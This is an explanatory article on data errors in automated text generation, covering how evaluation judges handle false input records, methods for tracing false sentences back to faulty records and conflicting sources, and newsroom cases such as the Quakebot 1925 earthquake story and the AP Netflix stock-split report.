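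In their example, the record describes Blue Spice as a pub by the riverside, and the text recommends it as a riverside place to bring children. The text omits that Blue Spice is a pub and adds a claim about children that isn't in the record. On restaurant descriptions, the method agreed with a hand-written checking script 93% of the time. On a more varied data set, it agreed with human ratings only 78% of the time, but the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found that the method was right in 42 of them.

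A data error passes this test. The method turns the false Mozart record into "The birthplace of Mozart is Vienna", which follows from the generated text, "Mozart was born in 1756 in Vienna". The text also follows from the record, so the method reports no error. If the generator had written the correct "Salzburg", the method would have reported both an omission and a hallucination.

A score calculated only from the record and the text cannot detect a data error, even with a better network. If Mozart was born in Vienna in one world and in Salzburg in another, but the record and the text are the same in both, the score must also be the same, although the text is true in one world and false in the other. Detecting the error requires some information about the world.

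Language models have such information from their training, and researchers now often use them as judges of other models' output. But they usually instruct the judge to ignore that information. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) told their judge that the record was "the complete and ONLY source of truth" and that it should never penalise implausibility. In one example from their instructions, the record identifies a Czech national park as "the main railway station building in Prague", and a sentence repeating this gets full marks.

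They then tested what happens when the records are false. They took facts about Czech and Slovak local subjects and made false versions by swapping in other people, places or dates. Nine models wrote sentences from both versions, and a judge model, Kimi K3, rated the sentences for faithfulness from 1 to 5. The average was 4.49 for true records and 4.44 for false ones. The scores should be close, because faithfulness measures whether a sentence matches its record, but someone who saw only the 4.44 would have no reason to suspect the data.

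Asking the judges which records were false did not work well either. Kimi K3 labelled 44% of the true items as false, and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview labelled 45% of the false items as true. The judges would presumably do better on well-known facts such as Mozart's birthplace. But in practice, wrong records are more likely to involve recent facts, such as last night's score or a company's latest earnings, which a model could not have learned in training.

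The judges' own knowledge still seems to affect their ratings a little. Kimi K3's ratings were 0.35 points higher than those of human annotators on true records, but only 0.16 points higher on false ones. This 0.19-point difference is too small to reveal a data error, but it is larger than the 0.05-point gap between the two averages, so Kochelka and colleagues are right not to conclude much from that gap.

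The judges in Song and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked individual errors. Their instructions define a fact as incorrect if it contradicts the data and uncheckable if it cannot be checked in the data. Thomson and Reiter use almost the same labels, but apply them to statements that are untrue and statements that public sources can't settle. In the example that Song and colleagues gave the judges, the record gives an actor's birth year as 1981 and the text gives 1991, so 1991 is an error. If 1981 were a typing mistake for 1991, the judge would still have to mark the true year as wrong. The two judges ranked systems very similarly, with a correlation of 0.955, but they used the same data, so their agreement is no evidence that the data were right.

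The reverse of a data error is a true statement that the source doesn't support. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring language models for misbehaviour, reports that a judge flagged a correct explanation of DNA replication because the passage did not contain it. Under a fidelity standard, this was correct. The judge also marked a conflict between an article that said the musician B.B. King had 30 Grammy nominations and a model's summary that called him a 15-time winner. That decision is more doubtful, because someone can have 30 nominations and 15 wins. In van Deemter's terms, the summary was unsupported but did not contradict the article.

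Grounding benchmarks, which test whether a model's answers stick to a supplied document, have the same limit. The one by Jacovi and colleagues contains 1,719 requests, each with a document from the web. Three judge models decide whether the document supports the response, and a response fails if it contains a single unsupported claim. The researchers removed creative tasks, trivial requests and unreadable scans, but did not mention checking whether the documents were true. A model that summarised a false document perfectly would get full credit.

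The original judges also missed many plain departures from the document. On one test set, they passed between 32% and 56% of the responses that human labelers had found unsupported. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced better judges and put the grounding test beside separate tests of memory and web search. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on grounding with 74.2%, but got 63.2% on questions answered from memory. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, got 69.0% on grounding and 76.4% on memory. The results show that sticking to a document and knowing the facts are different abilities. The scores can't be combined to count data errors, because the tests use different questions and no single claim gets a verdict on both.

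### Why two totals are not enough

Suppose an evaluator checks the same 100 claims against both standards and finds that 5 are unfaithful to the record and 7 are false. Subtracting 5 from 7 gives the correct number of data errors, 2, only if all 5 unfaithful claims are also false.

Let *k* be the number of claims that are both unfaithful and false, which can be anything from 0 to 5. Then 7 − *k* claims are faithful but false.

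| Unfaithful and false (*k*) | Faithful but false | Unfaithful but true | Faithful and true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | 88 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 91 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 93 |

Every row has 5 unfaithful claims and 7 false ones, but the number of false claims that agree with the record ranges from 2 to 7. Equal totals don't determine this number either. With 5 unfaithful claims and 5 false ones, it could be anywhere from 0 to 5.

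Past results can suggest where in the range the answer lies. If outside material is wrong as often as Maynez and colleagues found in 2020, four or five of the unfaithful claims here would be false, and the other two or three false claims would be faithful. That rate is too old to rely on for current models.

An evaluator can know only by labeling each claim for both truth and fidelity to the record. To explain the false claims, an evaluator can save some work by checking truth first, because only the 7 false claims then need to be compared with the record. Checking fidelity first saves much less, because 95 claims would pass and any of them could still be false.

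The result is a count of claims, not of faulty records. As the football example showed, one incomplete list of goals can make most of a report false, so 7 faithful but false claims might all come from one mistake. A claim that is both unfaithful and false can also hide a wrong record, as the Prague sentence did.

### Should a data error count against the system?

One reason to count faithful but false output as an error is that the reader gets a false sentence whether the fault lies in the system or its data. Thomson and colleagues cite an industry panel which stressed that even rare errors can make users lose trust in a system and stop using it. Users are unlikely to be more forgiving when the data supplier is at fault.

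The argument against scoring text for truth is that the score would no longer measure the generator. Two copies of the same program would get different scores if one had a worse data supplier, and its developer could not close the gap by changing the code. A truth score also rewards a generator for replacing a value in its record with one from memory whenever the remembered value is right. That could be dangerous in a hospital, where a doctor reading a summary of a patient's chart needs to know what the chart contains. If the program changed a suspicious value without reporting it, nobody would learn that the chart was wrong.

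Much of this disagreement goes away once the score's purpose is clear. Fidelity to the input is the fairer standard for comparing generators, but the decision to publish should depend on whether the text is true. A data error should count against the service that supplies the text to readers, because it chose the data, but not against a generator that was simply given the data.

This division is harder to apply when a language model searches the web and picks its own sources. If the model accurately repeats a false page, the page is a wrong input record, but the model also chose that page over others. A fidelity score that only compares the output with the chosen page would give the model full marks without measuring how well it chose.

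## How is a false sentence traced to the record behind it?

Van Miltenburg and colleagues outline a two-step search. Comparing the input data with external sources can show that a statement is factually wrong, and tracing the error back to the data source can then show that it is a data error. The search can be difficult in practice because the external source may also be wrong, one sentence may depend on dozens of values, and someone may have changed the record since the generator used it.

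### From the sentence to the source

In the invented football match, team A won 3-2, but the list of goals was missing two of the three scored by A's striker. The generated report included the sentence "The defeat ends A's run of four straight wins." If a supporter complained, the publisher could trace the sentence in six steps.

1. Isolate the claim. The sentence makes two claims that can be true or false separately: that A lost, and that A had won exactly four matches in a row before this one. Only the first is false.
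2. List the records that the claim depends on. The defeat comes from the list of goals. The run of four comes from A's previous five results, because a fifth win would have made the run longer.
3. Compare the text with the record. The list has one goal for A and two for B, so "defeat" follows from it. This step needs the copy that the generator received, since the live version may have changed.
4. Compare the record with external references. The league's website and a newspaper both give the score as 3-2, so the record is probably wrong.
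5. Follow the record upstream. The publisher checks its own database, then the file that the data supplier sent, then the log that the supplier's observer typed in the stadium. The fault lies at the earliest stage that has the wrong value.
6. Run the rerun test. The publisher corrects the list, generates the report again and sees whether the defeat disappears.

The trace can stall at the fourth step if no reference covers the claim. Thomson and Reiter give the example of a player's scoring average partway through a season. Their sources had figures only for single games and whole seasons.

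The fifth step may lead to another program. If the supplier's file had all five goals and the publisher's database had three, the publisher's import software lost two of them. This is still a data error for the generator, because the record it received was false, even though a bug elsewhere caused the error. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, compared stock and flight data across dozens of websites and found similar mistakes. After the company Sybase stopped trading, a few sites attached its old symbol, SY, to a different company called Salvepar. Another site gave a figure as 76 billion where most gave 76 million.

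Sometimes a correct value becomes an error because it is entered in the wrong field. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a paper that tests language models with questions drawn from the public database Wikidata, found that Wikidata often listed the foundry that cast a sculpture as its "creator". For example, it credited Giacometti's *L'Homme qui marche I* to the foundry Susse Frères. Checking only whether Susse Frères had worked on the sculpture would not have revealed the error.

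### What the comparisons can show

The two comparisons, text with record and record with references, lead to the following diagnoses.

| Does the text match the record? | Does the record match the references? | Diagnosis | Result of the rerun test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | System bug | There is nothing to correct, and the error can return |
| Yes | No, the record is wrong | Data error | The error disappears |
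| No | No, the record is wrong | Both at once | The text may still be false |
| Yes | No, the reference is wrong | False alarm | The "correction" makes a true text false |
| Yes | Yes | No error, or one that record and reference share | There is nothing to correct |

Both comparisons are useful even when the first reveals a fault. A developer who fixed only the bug behind "Mozart was born in Prague" would then publish "Vienna", which is also false. Diagnosing a bug also takes care, because a true record can be so incomplete or badly laid out that the generator misreads it.

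False alarms can arise without anyone making a mistake. *Common Data Format (CDF)* (2025), a proposal for a shared format for football data, explains that data companies differ in how they divide a match into events and how they define those events. *VERSA* (2026) describes a program that checks whether the recorded events follow one another logically. The program flagged 21% of events in Spanish league data from the company StatsBomb and 38% in English league data from Wyscout. Most of the Wyscout flags arose because the program required an entry each time a player received a pass, and Wyscout does not record when passes are received.

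Two sources can also give different financial figures without either being wrong. *Reclassified to Conform* (2026) compares figures taken from company filings with those of a commercial data vendor. In its random sample, 833 mismatches came from per-share figures that the vendor had adjusted for later share splits, and 532 came from the vendor's own definitions of items such as net income. If a company splits every share in two, earnings of $4 a share in an old filing become $2 in the vendor's data, because the same earnings are divided among twice as many shares.

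A rounding difference can look like a factual conflict. In *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables*, Cappa, Kong and colleagues (2025) report death rates for climbers on K2 of 29.5% in the Chinese Wikipedia, 26.5% in the Italian and 26.4% in the German. They calculated the German figure from 80 deaths in 302 ascents, which is 26.49% and rounds to 26.5%. The German and Italian tables therefore agree, and only the Chinese figure needs an explanation.

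### Why one rerun may not be enough

If a generator always writes the same text from the same record, rerunning it once shows whether the correction worked. But many generators can write different texts from the same record. Even PASS, the rule-based program for Dutch football reports, picks its sentences at random, and language models usually choose each word partly by chance. A false claim might then disappear from the second text even if the correction didn't work.

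Let *p* be the chance that the false claim appears in a single run with the original record. If correcting the record made no difference, *n* reruns would all omit the claim with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 30%, one rerun without the claim is weak evidence that the record caused it, because that would happen 70% of the time anyway. Nine such reruns in a row would happen only 4% of the time. When *p* is 10%, it takes 29 to bring the probability below 5%.

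The investigator therefore also has to run the original record several times to estimate *p*. Everything except the record should stay the same, including the model version, the instructions and the settings. Most language models have a "temperature" setting that controls randomness. Setting it to zero makes the output vary less, so fewer reruns are needed, but it may hide errors that readers see at the normal setting.

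If the false claim appears in 18 of 20 texts generated from the original record and 2 of 20 from the corrected one, the record was the main cause, but the generator sometimes makes the same mistake without it. This could happen if a language model learned "Mozart was born in Vienna" in training and then received a record that also gave Vienna. The comparisons in the table would suggest a pure data error, since the text matches a false record, but the rerun test can show that the model would have written "Vienna" anyway. Another check is to put a third city, such as Graz, in the record and see whether the text changes to match.

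If the error persists in every rerun, the correction may not have reached the generator. The program could be reading a stored copy of the old record, or taking the value from a second field that nobody corrected.

### How much does a mismatch prove?

Suppose that records are wrong 2% of the time and references 1% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 values, 200 records are wrong, and the reference is right about 198 of them. The other 9,800 records are right, but the reference is wrong about 98 of them. That makes 296 mismatches in which exactly one side is wrong, and the record is at fault in 198, or 67%. The remaining third are false alarms. (Record and reference are both wrong for two more values, which hardly affects the result.)

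A second independent reference makes it much easier to tell whether the record is wrong. Both references are right for about 196 of the 200 wrong records, and both are wrong for only about one of the 9,800 correct ones. If they agree with each other and not with the record, the record is wrong in about 196 of 197 cases, or 99.5%. The true figure would be a little higher, because two wrong references will often give different values.

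If the second reference copies everything from the first, it will agree whether the first is right or wrong, and the probability stays at 67%. A second reference that copies half of its values from the first raises the probability to about 80%, and one that copies a tenth raises it to about 95%.

Copying between the record and the reference does more harm, because it hides errors. When a record matches an independent reference, the chance that it is wrong drops from 2% to about 0.02% at most. But if both values came from the same supplier, a match leaves that chance at 2%.

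The result also depends heavily on the error rates. If the reference were wrong 20% of the time instead of 1%, fewer than one in ten mismatches would be due to a faulty record. Researchers have measured error rates that high.

### How often are structured data wrong?

Li and colleagues chose stocks and flights because they expected those data to be fairly clean. In July 2011 they collected figures for 1,000 stocks from 55 websites, and in December they collected data on 1,200 flights from 38 websites. They ignored small differences, such as times within ten minutes of each other. On average, a site gave correct values for 86% of the stock data and 80% of the flight data. Accuracy on flights ranged from 43% to 99%. One stock site, which had stopped updating its data on 1 June, was 6% accurate.

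On the days the researchers examined closely, the sites disagreed about 83% of the stock values and 39% of the flight values. To find out why, the researchers checked 25 values of each kind by hand. Nearly half of the stock disagreements came from ambiguity, for instance when one site gave a dividend for the quarter and another for the year. A third came from outdated values, and 11% seemed to be plain errors. For flights, plain errors caused 56% of the disagreements. A third came from ambiguity, because some sites counted a flight as departed when it took off and others when it left the gate.

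These accuracy figures depend on the references the researchers used. For flights, they used the airlines' websites. For stocks, they took a vote among five well-known financial sites, including Bloomberg. Bloomberg scored only 83%, possibly because it defines some statistics differently. So the 86% average measures agreement with a majority of popular sites, and some of the "errors" would be false alarms in a trace.

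More recent studies cover other kinds of data, but most test something narrower than whether the data is true. In *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026) examined about 600,000 statements from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia that researchers use as input for text generators. They checked whether each statement linked the right types of thing. Between 15% and 18% failed in each of three samples. One failed statement gave the medieval physician Ibn al-Tilmidh's occupation as "Baghdad". Some of the failed statements were true but broke an overly strict rule. For example, the statement that Albert Einstein's academic discipline was physics failed because DBpedia's rules allowed only journals to have a discipline.

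After the researchers removed suspect statements and relaxed some of the rules, their annotators judged 98% of the remaining statements about well-known subjects to be valid, but they had instructions to ignore factual accuracy. The false statement "Mozart was born in Vienna" would pass because Mozart is a person and Vienna is a place.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, about 75% of the questions about headquarters had outdated answers. For example, Wikidata still placed Roku's headquarters in Los Gatos, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019. These questions were about obscure facts, so the figure is weak evidence about Wikidata as a whole, but it suggests that values that change over time deserve extra suspicion.

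In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues looked for Wikipedia facts that contradict something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. A language model searched for contradictions to 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3%. The real rate of contradictions is probably higher because the model could miss some. But a contradicted fact may be the correct one of the two. In a larger collection of contradictions, 55% were about numbers, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date.

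Errors of that size are easy to make when recording events by hand. For *A Unified Taxonomy and Multimodal Dataset for Events in Invasion Games* (2021), an expert rewatched four football matches and recorded events such as passes and shots frame by frame. Four matches are too few to generalise from, but the expert's records agreed poorly with a data company's, probably because the company's staff had to log everything live.

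Checking a second database for a missing sale can reveal almost nothing if both databases have the same gaps. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (2026) examined property sales missing from the data of two large American data brokers, Cotality and ATTOM. Of 5,615 sales missing from Cotality's data, 5,432 (97%) were also missing from ATTOM's. Brokers often buy data from one another, and an antitrust settlement had required Cotality to share data with ATTOM when both companies had other names.

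### Estimating reliability and detecting copies

When several references disagree, the simplest method is to take the most common value. Research on data fusion, also called truth discovery, tries to improve on this by estimating how reliable each source is and which sources copy from others. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, give an example in which five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. (MS is Microsoft and MSR is Microsoft Research.)

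| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | MS |
| DeWitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW |

Only source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 added a mistake about Stonebraker. A majority vote gives the wrong answer for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy because it counts source 3's errors three times. Without sources 4 and 5, the vote is right for everyone except Carey, for whom the three remaining sources all give different answers.

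The sources' reliability can break this tie. If a source has accuracy *A* and there are *n* equally likely wrong answers, its vote has weight *nA*/(1 − *A*). With *n* = 5 and accuracies of 97%, 60% and 40%, the weights of the first three sources are about 162, 7.5 and 3.3. An answer's score is the product of the weights of the sources that give it, or 1 if no source gives it. Three of the possible answers here have no source, so the probability that Carey works at UCI is 162 / (162 + 7.5 + 3.3 + 3), or about 92%.

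Nobody knows in advance how accurate each source is, and working that out requires knowing which answers are true. The method therefore starts by treating all sources as equally accurate and estimates the true answers. It then uses those answers to re-estimate each source's accuracy, and repeats both steps until the accuracies barely change.

The evidence for copying comes mainly from shared mistakes. Two good sources will often give the same true answer, but they will rarely make the same mistake independently because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two sources are each 80% accurate and every question has ten possible wrong answers. Independent sources will give the same wrong answer only 0.4% of the time. If the second source copies 80% of its answers from the first, this rises to about 16%, or 40 times as often, while shared true answers become only 1.2 times as common.

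Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookshops and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote gave the right authors for 71 books. Accounting for the shops' accuracy raised this to 79, and accounting for copying instead raised it to 83. Using both, and treating similar spellings as partial agreement, gave 89. The ten most-copied shops were not especially reliable, and a vote among them alone was right only 58% of the time.

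Copy detection can also lower accuracy. Li and colleagues found that adding it raised the share of correct flight values from 86.4% to 94.3%, but lowered the share for stocks from 90.8% to 89.2%. It treated prices very close to the true one as wrong, so it wrongly flagged sites that agreed on them as copiers. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that shared mistakes are little help when a site copies from a good source, because there are so few of them. Sites may also copy from one another indirectly, or from a third site that isn't in the data.

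A more basic problem arises when copies outnumber independent sources. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, studied this with 13 question-answering agents built on five language models. Six of the agents used the same weak model, Llama 3.2. On 160 exam questions, a majority vote was right 62% of the time. A classical method that estimates reliability from agreement was right only 50% of the time, because the six agents agreed with one another and so appeared reliable. Looking for shared mistakes doesn't solve this, because when copies dominate, their false answer is treated as true and isn't flagged as a mistake.

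Counting agents built on the same model as roughly one vote raised accuracy to 72% without any known answers. But this discounting usually lowered accuracy when the largest group was also the best one, and Berti-Equille found no way to tell which case applied without some known answers. With 20 known answers, simply choosing the best agent gave about 80% accuracy. A publisher choosing between data suppliers would probably gain more from checking a few dozen values against a primary source, such as official match sheets, than from a more sophisticated voting method.

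Language models can also choose between conflicting values. In *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026) gave models the 2011 flight data and scored them on F1, which combines the share of their answers that were right with the share of true values they found. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.91, against 0.82 for the best of four older methods. With the same instructions, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet scored 0.34, mostly because Claude Sonnet missed many values. GPT-4o-mini was almost perfect on scheduled times but scored 0.84 on actual departure times, which a report about delays would need.

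### What a system has to log

Tracing works only if the system kept the right information when it wrote the text. Database researchers call a record of where data came from and what happened to it provenance or lineage. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) mentions three established kinds. For the sentence about A's defeat, where-lineage would identify the file and fields that supplied the goals. Why-lineage would list the goals that led to the conclusion, and how-lineage would describe how the system counted each team's goals and compared the totals.

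For every text it publishes, a system should store at least:

- a full copy of the input record, with its version number;
- the time of the event, the time the supplier entered it and the time the generator fetched it;
- the supplier's name and, if possible, where the supplier got the value;
- the generator's version, instructions and settings, including the seed for any random choices.

A link to the database can't replace a saved copy of the record, because the data may change. Andrade and colleagues collected statements about the same 1,000 subjects twice, as part of two lists, and the two sets did not fully match because DBpedia had changed in between. A vendor that adjusts old per-share figures after a stock split creates the same problem. A sentence that matched its record when published may not match it a year later, and an investigator who has only the new record would wrongly suspect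 a bug.

The times help separate old values from wrong ones. If a flight site still lists a cancelled flight as due to arrive, the value may have been correct when the site last updated it. The supplier's name shows whether a reference is independent of the record. Without the name, the publisher has to guess whether the two are independent from the mistakes they share, as the data fusion methods do.

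Logs are less reliable as evidence if someone could have edited them. The system in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* keeps its provenance records in a hash-linked chain. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry would break the links that follow.

### When the source is the open web

A language model that searches the web has no fixed input record. It may read several pages and combine them with what it learned in training, and any of the pages could change the next day. The rerun test also fails, because the investigator can't correct someone else's website and a new search may return different pages. Saving the full text of everything the model received makes the test possible, because the investigator can then edit the saved copy and rerun the model with the search turned off.

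Comparison with external references also becomes less reliable, because the result can depend on which page the investigator opens. Semnani and colleagues found that other Wikipedia content contradicted 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS, a well-known fact-checking data set. For example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the French title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table put the title's creation 23 years earlier, in the year he was born. A checker who consulted only the table would have accepted the wrong date.

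Models are not yet good at choosing among such pages. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how far 13 models changed their answers when a named website contradicted them. The models did little better than chance at changing their answers more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

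Investigators often cannot trace an error on the web to its source, because pages copy one another without linking to the original, as Grokipedia often did with Wikipedia. An investigator with a saved copy of the page the model used can still show that the page was wrong and that the model repeated it accurately. Finding out who first got the value wrong may require records that nobody kept.

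## What caused the false earthquake report and other newsroom errors?

On 21 June 2017, the Los Angeles Times reported that a magnitude 6.8 earthquake had just struck near Santa Barbara, California. The earthquake was real, but it had happened in 1925. Within a day, seismologists and journalists had traced the story to a correct database edit, so almost every step from the record to the false article is documented.

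A program called Quakebot wrote the story. Its creator, the journalist and programmer Ken Schwencke, told Poynter (2014) that he began working on it after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. The code, which Schwencke called "embarrassingly simple", takes details such as the place, time and magnitude from emails that the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors earthquakes, sends to subscribers. It inserts these details into a ready-made text and saves the result as a draft. According to the Tow Center's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016), a staff member then checks the draft and publishes it with one click.

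### From a correct edit to a false story

Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* and iMediaEthics both draw on the newspaper's own account of what went wrong. The steps were:

1. A seismologist in Santa Barbara told the USGS that its database had the wrong location for the earthquake of 29 June 1925, which killed 13 people.
2. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) entered a better location. Egill Hauksson, a seismologist there, said that they entered it correctly.
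3. The software that sends out notifications treated the edited entry as a new earthquake and changed the year from 1925 to 2025.
4. The USGS server emailed subscribers an alert for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake, dated 29 June 2025.
5. Quakebot turned the alert into a story, which appeared at about 4:30 p.m. An automated tweet also went out.
6. At 4:55 p.m. the newspaper updated the story to say that the report was wrong.

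The third step is the least clear. Hauksson blamed Unix time, a common way to store dates as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and said that 1925 "wrapped around in the software and became 2025". That is probably not the whole explanation, because a standard 32-bit counter wraps around after 2³² seconds, or about 136 years, which would have moved the earthquake to 2061. A shift of exactly one century looks more like a program that stored the year as "25" and guessed the wrong century. Route Fifty also calls it a "Y2K-type glitch", after the two-digit years that worried programmers before 2000. A USGS spokesperson told KCBX, a local radio station, that the agency was still working out why the year had changed.

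The agency's web pages showed the edit correctly, and the false earthquake never appeared there. Anyone who compared the agency's email with its website would have found the conflict.

### One error, two diagnoses

The newspaper tweeted that "the USGS alert was incorrect". The USGS blamed its software, which had mistaken the Caltech research for "a current event", according to the agency's statement quoted in AP's *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*. These explanations agree about what happened but lead to different diagnoses because the newspaper and the agency ran different systems with different inputs.

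| What counts as the system | Its input record | Is the record true? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The USGS notification software | The corrected 1925 entry | Yes | System bug |
| Quakebot | The emailed alert | No | Data error |
| The whole chain, from database to story | The corrected 1925 entry | Yes | System bug |
| A program that summarises the newspaper's story | The story | No | Data error |

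The labels "system bug" and "data error" are therefore incomplete without saying what counts as the system. The most useful choice usually depends on who is asking. The newspaper could change Quakebot but not the agency's software, so for its staff the alert was the input. A reader who wants to know why a false story appeared may care more about the whole process, from the agency's software to the published story.

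The chain of events began with an older data error, a wrong location in the database. Correcting it triggered a bug, which produced a new data error for everyone who relied on the emails.

Quakebot may not have been completely faithful to its input either. LAist's *L.A. Times' 'Quakebot' Erroneously Reports Massive Earthquake From 1925* describes the story as reporting that the earthquake "had just struck". If that is close to the original wording, the magnitude and place came from the alert but the timing did not, because the alert gave a date in 2025. The program seems to have treated every alert as recent, much like the rule that places every Memphis home game in Memphis. Here the alert's own date contradicted that assumption, so the program also had a bug on this point.

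### Which check would have stopped it?

The alert gave a date eight years and eight days in the future. A rule against publishing earthquakes with future dates would have stopped the story, and it takes about one line of code. According to the BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded*, news organisations across the US received the email, but because of the year, few reacted.

The newspaper told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews each Quakebot post before publication. Either someone approved this one without noticing the year, or it went out without the usual review. The newspaper called its tweet "automated", which suggests that no editor reviewed at least the tweet. The alerts also carry a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them.

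A check for future dates would have worked here partly by luck. If the software had sent the alert with the correct year, 1925, the date would have been in the past and the story could still have gone out as news. A better rule sets limits on both sides. If *s* is the time when the alert was sent and *q* the time of the earthquake, the program could publish only when

0 ≤ *s* − *q* ≤ 1 hour.

This check rejects a 2025 date because the difference is negative, and a 1925 date because the difference is about 92 years. The one-hour limit is arbitrary, and the program would need to allow for small differences between clocks.

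Date checks would not have helped in May 2015, when Quakebot published three other false stories. Sensors in Northern California had picked up signals from large earthquakes in Japan and Alaska, and the USGS mistakenly reported three earthquakes in California, with magnitudes from 4.8 to 5.5. The time of each report was plausible. (iMediaEthics repeats a claim from the website Gizmodo that the 2017 story was Quakebot's first known major mistake, which overlooks these three.)

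The Tow Center's guide suggests counting tweets in cases like these, because people who feel an earthquake often write about it before the official alert arrives. A USGS account counted zero tweets per minute containing the word "earthquake" for the false Californian events and 56 per minute for the real one off Japan.

The method could have failed in 2017. AP noted that nobody had tweeted about feeling the earthquake, although millions of people would have felt one of that size. But the alert set off dozens of automated tweets, along with messages from people who hoped that Californians were safe. A program that only counted uses of the word "earthquake" might have treated these as confirmation, even though the false alert had prompted them all. To avoid this error, the program would have to count only tweets sent before the alert or tweets from people who had felt shaking.

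### How Netflix shares "fell" by 71%

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, began automating its stories about company earnings in July 2014, using software from Automated Insights and data from Zacks Investment Research. Business Insider's *Humans* quotes one such story, from 15 July 2015, which stated that "Netflix shares have decreased 71% since the beginning of the year". The shares had in fact roughly doubled.

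Netflix had just split its stock. Netflix (2015) announced on 23 June that shareholders would receive six additional shares for each one they held, and that trading at the new price would begin on 15 July, which turned out to be the day of the earnings report. A split does not make anyone richer or poorer. Netflix closed at $702.60 on Tuesday 14 July, and Fox Business' *Netflix's Stock Now a Lot Cheaper After 7-for-1 Split Takes Effect* gives the equivalent price of a new share as $100.37, one-seventh as much.

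Netflix shares ended 2014 at $341.61, according to PortfolioSavvy's stock data page *NETFLIX INC*. Business Insider puts the price on 15 July at about $98. Comparing these prices gives the AP's figure, and either of two adjustments corrects it.

| Method | End of 2014 | 15 July 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $341.61 | $98 | −71% |
| Divide the old price by 7 | $48.80 | $98 | +101% |
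| Multiply the new price by 7 | $341.61 | $686 | +101% |

MarketWatch's *Netflix Stock Closes At Record $707.64* (2015), from before the split, reported that the shares were up 107% for the year on the Monday. This matches the rise from $341.61 to $707.64.

The same mistake can happen with any split. If a share's value has grown by a proportion *g* and the company splits each share into *k*, a calculation that ignores the split gives a change of (1 + *g*)/*k* − 1. With *k* = 7, a share that had risen to seven times its old price would appear unchanged.

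The story contained a second error of the same kind. According to Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*, the AP's headline reported that Netflix had missed forecasts, because the company earned 6 cents a share and analysts had expected 32. But this compared earnings per new share with a forecast per old share. Six cents per new share equals 42 cents per old share, so Netflix had beaten the forecast. *Netflix streams its way to another blockbuster quarter, share price soars* (Roberts, 2015) gives a lower forecast of 28 cents, which Netflix also beat.

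An AP reporter also misdated the split, placing it in the previous week in a separate story that Liedtke corrects in *Correction*.

### Wrong data or a missing adjustment?

On the day of the error, Lou Ferrara, an AP vice president, told Splinter that the agency did not yet know what had caused it and would have to review it. The AP does not seem to have published an explanation since. Splinter thought that the software might have received out-of-date estimates from its data source, which would make this a data error. Business Insider blamed the program for not adjusting for the split. The Tow Center's guide gave the same diagnosis six months later, treating the split as an unusual event that the designers should have foreseen.

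A fall of 71% results from comparing the new price with the old, unadjusted one, so the adjusted figure of $48.80 cannot have been the starting point. The program may have calculated the change from two prices it received, or it may have copied "−71%" from the supplier's data.

Both errors involve a factor of seven, so they probably had a common cause, but neither error shows what it was. A supplier might not yet have converted its older figures, or a program might have had no rule for splits.

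Both explanations could also be true. A program doesn't need a rule for stock splits as long as its supplier converts the old figures. Nobody would notice the missing rule until a company reported earnings before the supplier had finished converting them, which could easily happen on the first day of trading at the new price.

It is also unclear whether this was a data error, which requires a false value in the record. The share price really was $341.61 at the end of 2014, and 32 cents was a real forecast for a pre-split share. If the supplier's file labelled $341.61 as the closing price on 31 December, the record was true and the program made an invalid comparison. If the file labelled it as adjusted for splits, the record was false. Deciding between the two would require the file from that day and the agreed definitions of its fields.

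The error occurred because nobody put the old and new figures on the same basis before the story went out, but it is still unknown where the adjustment should have happened. Wherever that was, the error counts as a system bug for the AP's service as a whole, including its suppliers, because Netflix had announced the split three weeks earlier.

Mixed figures of this kind can remain in a data set for years. PortfolioSavvy's Netflix page for the end of 2014 gives the old share price alongside a count of 436.8 million shares. That looks like a count of new shares, because the company's quarterly profit of $26.3 million, at 6 cents a share, implies roughly 440 million shares. Multiplying the page's price by its share count gives a company value of $149 billion, about seven times too high.

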